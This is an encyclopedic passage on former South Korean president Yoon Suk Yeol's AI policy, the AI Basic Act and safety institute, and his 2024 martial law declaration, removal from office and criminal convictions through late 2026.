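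Yoon called for a "national all-out effort," according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). The government planned to build a national AI computing center with private investors at a cost of about 2 trillion won. Companies pledged to invest 65 trillion won in AI by 2027, about seven times what the government had promised in April. The plan therefore depended heavily on businesses, some of which would probably have spent part of the money anyway. The goal of third place was also vague, since the announcement did not explain how to measure it.

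Yoon's research budget conflicted with these ambitions. In June 2023 he ordered a review of research money that he said recipients were dividing up among themselves. His government then proposed cutting research and development spending from about 31 trillion won in 2023 to 25.9 trillion in 2024, the first reduction in 33 years. The Assembly restored some of the money, bringing the budget to 26.5 trillion. In February 2024 security guards dragged a graduate out of a ceremony at KAIST, a leading science university, after he shouted at Yoon to restore the budget.

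The government then changed course and proposed 29.7 trillion won for 2025, still below the headline figure for 2023. It had said it would protect strategic fields, including AI, from the cut. But AI research also depends on graduate students and basic science, and a laboratory that let people go cannot easily rehire them a year later.

Ramage's *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts* lists dozens of summits, funds and plans from Yoon's term but omits the cut. Ramage's employer, the Korea Economic Institute of America, is a registered agent of a South Korean public body.

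### The safety institute and the AI Basic Act

Yoon's government established South Korea's AI safety institute. Yoon mentioned the plan in his opening remarks at the Seoul summit, and the science minister announced there that it would open within a state research institute. It opened in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024 (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024), six days before Yoon declared martial law.

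On opening day the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said he hoped the Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act and that it would be compatible with the EU's AI law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. An earlier draft had failed to pass before the Seoul summit and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended a week after the summit. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, this cast doubt on Yoon's promise of a top-three place. It was also awkward for Yoon because he was asking other countries to agree on rules.

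The new Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, twelve days after suspending Yoon. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favor, so the parties could still agree on AI during the crisis. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Act covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights, for example in hiring, lending or medicine. Companies must check whether their systems qualify before offering them. They must also tell users when a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and label AI-generated content, with clearer notice for realistic fakes. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *Drawing Our Company's 'AI Map'*, explains that a shop that builds another firm's language model into its customer chatbot is covered, while a company whose staff only use AI to summarize internal documents generally is not.

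Yoon deserves only part of the credit for this law. His government wanted one, and the labelling rules address the deepfakes he often warned about. The Act also gave a legal basis to the safety institute and the national AI committee he had already set up. But lawmakers wrote the final compromise, and Yoon was suspended when it passed, so he could not sign or veto it.

### AI policy after Yoon

Lee Jae Myung, who became president in June 2025, kept Yoon's main goal. In *'Top Three in AI' Comes Within Sight*, a review of Lee's first year, Yoon So-jin (2026) writes that Lee's government set a target of third place when it took office, and that the target looked rather reckless at the time. Yoon Suk Yeol had set the same target in April 2024. Lee has also used similar language. On 28 November 2026 he promised to mobilize all government resources for the AI race, according to IANS's *Lee vows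 all-out efforts to lead global AI race* (2026).

Lee replaced Yoon's committee in September 2025 with a larger Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which he also chairs. He kept the computing center too, but two tenders in mid-2025 attracted no bidders. His government eased the terms, and a group led by Samsung SDS took on the project. Lee reversed Yoon's approach to research spending, proposing a record 35.3 trillion won for 2026.

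The AI Basic Act remains in force, and in its first year the government has put guidance ahead of punishment. Shim (2026), in *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference for Global Regulation*, presents this approach as a possible model for other countries. That praise comes from Amazon's cloud business, one of the companies that benefit from light enforcement. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Go?*, reports criticism that the Act leaves it unclear who owes which duties, and that victims lack a proper procedure for redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

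Amendments that took effect in July 2026 directed public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and added support for people who struggle to use AI. In November Lee's council advised ministries to amend the Basic Act or other laws before writing new ones. According to Park Jong-jin's *'AI Legislative Framework' Puts the Basic Act First* (2026), lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year Assembly.

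Yoon's "new digital order" has largely disappeared, though Lee did not abandon AI diplomacy and chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. Lee's government worries more about access to the technology, and has been funding South Korean models that could compete with the world's best. Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha Jung-woo, the AI council's new vice chairman, said in August 2026 that the project needed a review of whether it was still viable. But Ha insisted that South Korea must be able to build such models itself, because the United States had restricted exports of an advanced Anthropic model in June and could do so again.

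## Martial law, removal from office and the criminal cases

On the night of 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law, which puts the military in charge of civil functions and can suspend some rights. The Assembly voted to end it within three hours. Courts have since ruled on whether the declaration was lawful, whether it justified removing him from office, and whether he committed insurrection. These questions have different legal tests, because a president can break the law without the offence being serious enough for removal, and the judges who convicted Yoon of insurrection said that declaring martial law unlawfully was not enough to make him guilty.

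### When a president may declare martial law

Under Article 77 of the constitution, a president may declare martial law in a war or similar emergency if the country needs troops for a military purpose or to keep public order. Yoon declared emergency martial law, the stronger of two kinds. The Martial Law Act allows it only during hostilities or when disorder considerably impedes the work of the government and the courts, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect.

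The cabinet must discuss a declaration of martial law beforehand, the prime minister and the relevant ministers must countersign it, and the president must notify the Assembly without delay. Emergency martial law allows special measures on warrants, the press, public gatherings, and the powers of the executive and the courts, but it gives the president no such power over the Assembly. If a majority of all Assembly members vote to end martial law, the president must comply. Members can hold that vote only if they can meet, so the courts later looked closely at what soldiers did at the Assembly.

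### The night of 3 December

Yoon seems to have considered martial law for about a year before declaring it. Yeo In-hyung, who headed military counterintelligence, told prosecutors that Yoon first spoke of "emergency action" in late December 2023 and raised martial law more often after his party lost the April 2024 election. In September 2024 Yoon appointed Kim Yong-hyun, who had attended his high school, as defense minister. Opposition politicians warned that month that martial law was coming, and Yoon's office called the claim "groundless."

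Shortly before the declaration, Yoon briefly explained its purpose to Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and nine other cabinet members. At 10:27 p.m. he announced on television the country's first martial law since 1980. He accused the Democratic Party of "anti-state activities," of siding with North Korean communists and of running a "legislative dictatorship."

The army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander. His decree, *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo*, took effect at 11 p.m. and banned all political activity, including by the Assembly and the parties. It put the media under military control and ordered the trainee doctors who had walked out in February to return within 48 hours.

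Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had gathered to vote. He also phoned the national police chief six times. Police closed off the grounds, and some members climbed the walls to get in. Meanwhile, Kim Yong-hyun had told Yeo to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders. Other troops entered the National Election Commission, took the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

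At 1:02 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

### Two impeachment votes

Yoon apologized on 7 December and promised not to declare martial law again. The Assembly voted on impeaching him the same day, and all but three People Power Party members boycotted the vote. Only 195 members took part, short of the 200 needed, so the ballots were not counted.

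The party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, who had been a target for arrest, proposed that Yoon withdraw from state affairs and resign early while the prime minister governed in consultation with the party. The Democratic Party's floor leader called this a "second coup," and it had no obvious constitutional basis. Yoon ended the plan on 12 December by vowing to "fight to the end" and defending martial law as an "act of governance." Han Dong-hoon then publicly backed impeachment.

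On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, with three abstentions and eight invalid ballots. At least 12 members of his party voted to impeach him. Han Duck-soo became acting president.

The Constitutional Court then had only six of its nine justices, and removing a president takes six votes. Han Duck-soo refused to fill the vacancies, and on 27 December the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement, Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok, appointed two justices. The court reinstated Han in March 2025.

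### The Constitutional Court's ruling

On 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) translates the verdict, which the acting chief justice, Moon Hyung-bae, read out. In it, the court rejected the argument that martial law is too political a decision for judges to review, and upheld all five of the Assembly's charges.

The justices found that there was no actual emergency when Yoon declared martial law. Yoon blamed the opposition's impeachments, bills and budget cuts. But on 3 December only two impeachment cases were under way, against a prosecutor and the head of the broadcasting regulator. The bills he objected to had not taken effect, because he had vetoed them or withheld his signature. The budget cuts had passed only a committee and concerned 2025, while the government was still spending the 2024 budget. Yoon had also broken the procedural rules.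 He gave ministers no chance to express their opinions, did not obtain their countersignatures and did not notify the Assembly.

By sending troops and police to the Assembly, Yoon obstructed its power to end martial law and violated its members' right to vote and immunity from arrest. The court said he also breached the army's political neutrality by setting soldiers against ordinary citizens. It condemned the decree for similar reasons, since the decree banned all work by the Assembly and the parties. The operation at the election commission was a warrantless search that infringed the commission's independence.

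The last charge concerned the attempt to locate people for possible arrest. The targets included a recently retired chief justice, and the court held that this pressured sitting judges, who could infer that the executive might arrest them too.

Two justices wanted future impeachment trials to apply the rule against hearsay evidence more strictly, while two others defended applying it flexibly. A fifth justice called for a law to limit how often the Assembly can reintroduce a failed impeachment motion.

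The court did not decide whether Yoon had committed insurrection. The Assembly's side had dropped that criminal charge during the trial and argued instead that the same acts violated the constitution. Yoon argued that the impeachment vote would have failed without the charge, but the court called this hypothetical.

### A warning to parliament

Yoon's main defense was that he had declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition's conduct. In a closing statement that djournal.kr published in translation, he asked how an insurrection could last two hours. He said he had sent a small number of unarmed, experienced soldiers and had expected the Assembly to demand an end to martial law quickly.

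The court answered that a warning is not a lawful purpose for martial law and that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough to justify it. Hong, a South Korean judge who translated the full decision, quotes it in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* as requiring "an actual crisis that cannot be managed by police power alone."

The court also found that Yoon had done far more than warn. If he had expected the Assembly to end martial law, he would have had no reason to order soldiers to remove its members before they could vote. The court attributed the short duration of martial law to members of the public who resisted, and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, rather than to Yoon.

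### The election computers

Yoon also said that he had sent troops to the election commission to check its computers, which he claimed were vulnerable to hacking. In 2023 the commission, the National Intelligence Service and the national internet security agency had inspected the commission's systems together and found weaknesses. But the commission said that the inspection found no sign that North Korea had broken in, and that most of the weaknesses were fixed before the April 2024 election. It added that weaknesses in the system did not mean that anyone had rigged an election, and that courts had rejected the fraud claims. It also noted that Yoon himself had been elected president under the system he was questioning.

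Three days after the troops arrived, the commission called their entry "unconstitutional and unlawful" and asked for criminal investigations, The Korea Times reported. The Constitutional Court agreed that the entry was unlawful and ruled that suspicions of fraud do not amount to a national crisis. It noted that the commission had introduced a manual check of ballots during counting and round-the-clock camera footage of ballot storage sites. The manual check is the more important safeguard, because anyone who altered the computers' totals would also have to get past people looking at the paper ballots.

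### Why the violations justified removal

The court removes a president only for serious violations. In 2004 it found that Roh Moo-hyun had broken the law but kept him in office because the violations were not serious enough. The court weighs the benefit of protecting the constitution against the harm of removing an elected president. In Yoon's case it said the benefit "clearly" outweighed the harm, because he had used the army against other constitutional bodies and repeated earlier presidents' abuse of emergency powers.

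The justices did criticize the Assembly, saying it should have respected minority opinions and sought compromise. The opposition's impeachment motions had raised concerns that it was using impeachment as a political tool, and the Assembly's budget committee had, for the first time, passed only cuts. The court said that Yoon's belief that the Assembly was abusing its power deserved "political respect," and that neither side alone was to blame for the conflict.

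But Yoon had lawful remedies. He could veto bills, and the Constitutional Court could reject impeachments, as it had done with his interior minister. He had also been able to seek a friendlier Assembly in the April 2024 election, but voters did not give him one. This is the most persuasive part of the ruling because the court accepted much of Yoon's complaint and still explained why martial law was the wrong response.

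The removal led to an early election on 3 June 2025, which Lee Jae Myung won.

### Arrest and the life sentence

A sitting president is immune from most criminal charges, but not insurrection. On 3 January 2025 presidential guards stopped investigators from arresting Yoon at his residence. On 15 January police and the CIO, the agency Moon had created to investigate high-ranking officials, took him into custody. A judge approved a longer detention on 19 January, the date Hong gives for the arrest, and prosecutors indicted him a week later. A court released him in March over the timing of the indictment, but he returned to custody in July.

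Yoon's lawyers argued that neither the CIO nor prosecutors had authority to investigate insurrection. They relied on the kind of limits on prosecutors that Yoon had fought as prosecutor general. The trial court rejected the argument, holding that both could investigate insurrection because it was directly connected to abuse of authority.

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment. The special counsel had asked for the death penalty. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years.

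According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), insurrection under the Criminal Act requires a riot, meaning force sufficient to disturb the peace of a region, and intent to subvert the constitutional order. This includes intent to use force to prevent a constitutional body from doing its work. The court refused to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection, because doing so might make a president facing a real threat hesitate to command the army.

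The judges found Yoon guilty because he sent armed forces to stop the Assembly from functioning. They noted that he had no plan for withdrawing the forces, and they treated his repeated talk of warning the Assembly as proof that he meant to paralyze it. That inference seems weak by itself, since someone could want to warn an assembly without wanting to shut it down. The orders to block and remove Assembly members are much better evidence.

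The court acknowledged that the constitution offers too few ways to break a deadlock between president and Assembly. But it treated the damage to South Korea's reputation and the deeper political divisions as aggravating factors when it sentenced Yoon. Jang Dong-hyuk, the People Power Party's leader, rejected the verdict, defended Yoon's reasons for martial law and accused the new government of controlling the judges.

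### What the Han Duck-soo ruling requires

The Supreme Court has not yet heard Yoon's insurrection case, but on 19 November 2026 it ruled in the case of his prime minister, Han Duck-soo. An appeals court had reduced Han's sentence for his part in the insurrection from 23 years to 15. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026).

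The justices separated what Han did before the declaration from what he did after it. Beforehand, he had suggested a cabinet meeting and helped summon ministers, which prosecutors said he did to make the declaration look properly discussed. EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Supreme Court Sends Han’s Martial Law Case Back* (2026) reports that the court found insufficient proof of his intent when he proposed the meeting. A cabinet meeting could have given Yoon legal cover or allowed ministers to talk him out of the plan.

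After the declaration, Han pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly and other institutions and cutting off power and water to some news outlets. The court held that these acts amounted to taking part in the insurrection. It also upheld his convictions for falsifying a martial law document after the event and having it destroyed.

In effect, prosecutors must prove what a defendant intended at the time of each act, and cannot use later conduct to show that an earlier, ambiguous act had a criminal purpose. This could help Yoon contest some evidence about his preparations, but it probably will not help him much with the orders he gave that night, which are harder to explain innocently. The ruling also hurts him, because Han could not have taken part in an insurrection unless there was one, so the Supreme Court has in effect accepted that the events of 3 December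 were an insurrection.

### The other criminal cases

Yoon's main cases stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Charge | Outcome | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment | Under appeal, with a ruling reportedly due on 26 January 2027 |
| Obstructing his arrest, and related offenses | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |
| Benefiting the enemy and abuse of authority, over drones sent to North Korea | 23 years, reduced from 30 | Appeals court ruling of 4 December 2026 |
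| False statements in the 2022 presidential campaign | Conviction | Court ruling in 2026 |
| Perjury as a witness at Han Duck-soo's trial | Acquittal | Final |

The drone case concerns flights over Pyongyang in about October 2024. Prosecutors said Yoon ordered the flights to provoke North Korea into a response that would justify martial law. One drone crashed near the city, exposing military secrets. In June 2026, a trial court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison.

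The appeals court interpreted the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, a person commits the crime only by actually undermining the country's military interests. According to Zhang and Sun's *Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to 23 Years on Appeal in "Drone Incident" Case* (2026), the judges cleared Yoon of some counts but upheld the central conviction because they found that the operation had harmed those interests in several ways. They called the attempt to provoke North Korea "highly reprehensible."

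The court also found that Yoon approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, which undermines his claim that he was responding to an obstructive parliament. The budget cuts and the last impeachment motions he complained of came in late November and early December. By then, by the court's account, he had already been trying to bring about an emergency for more than a month.
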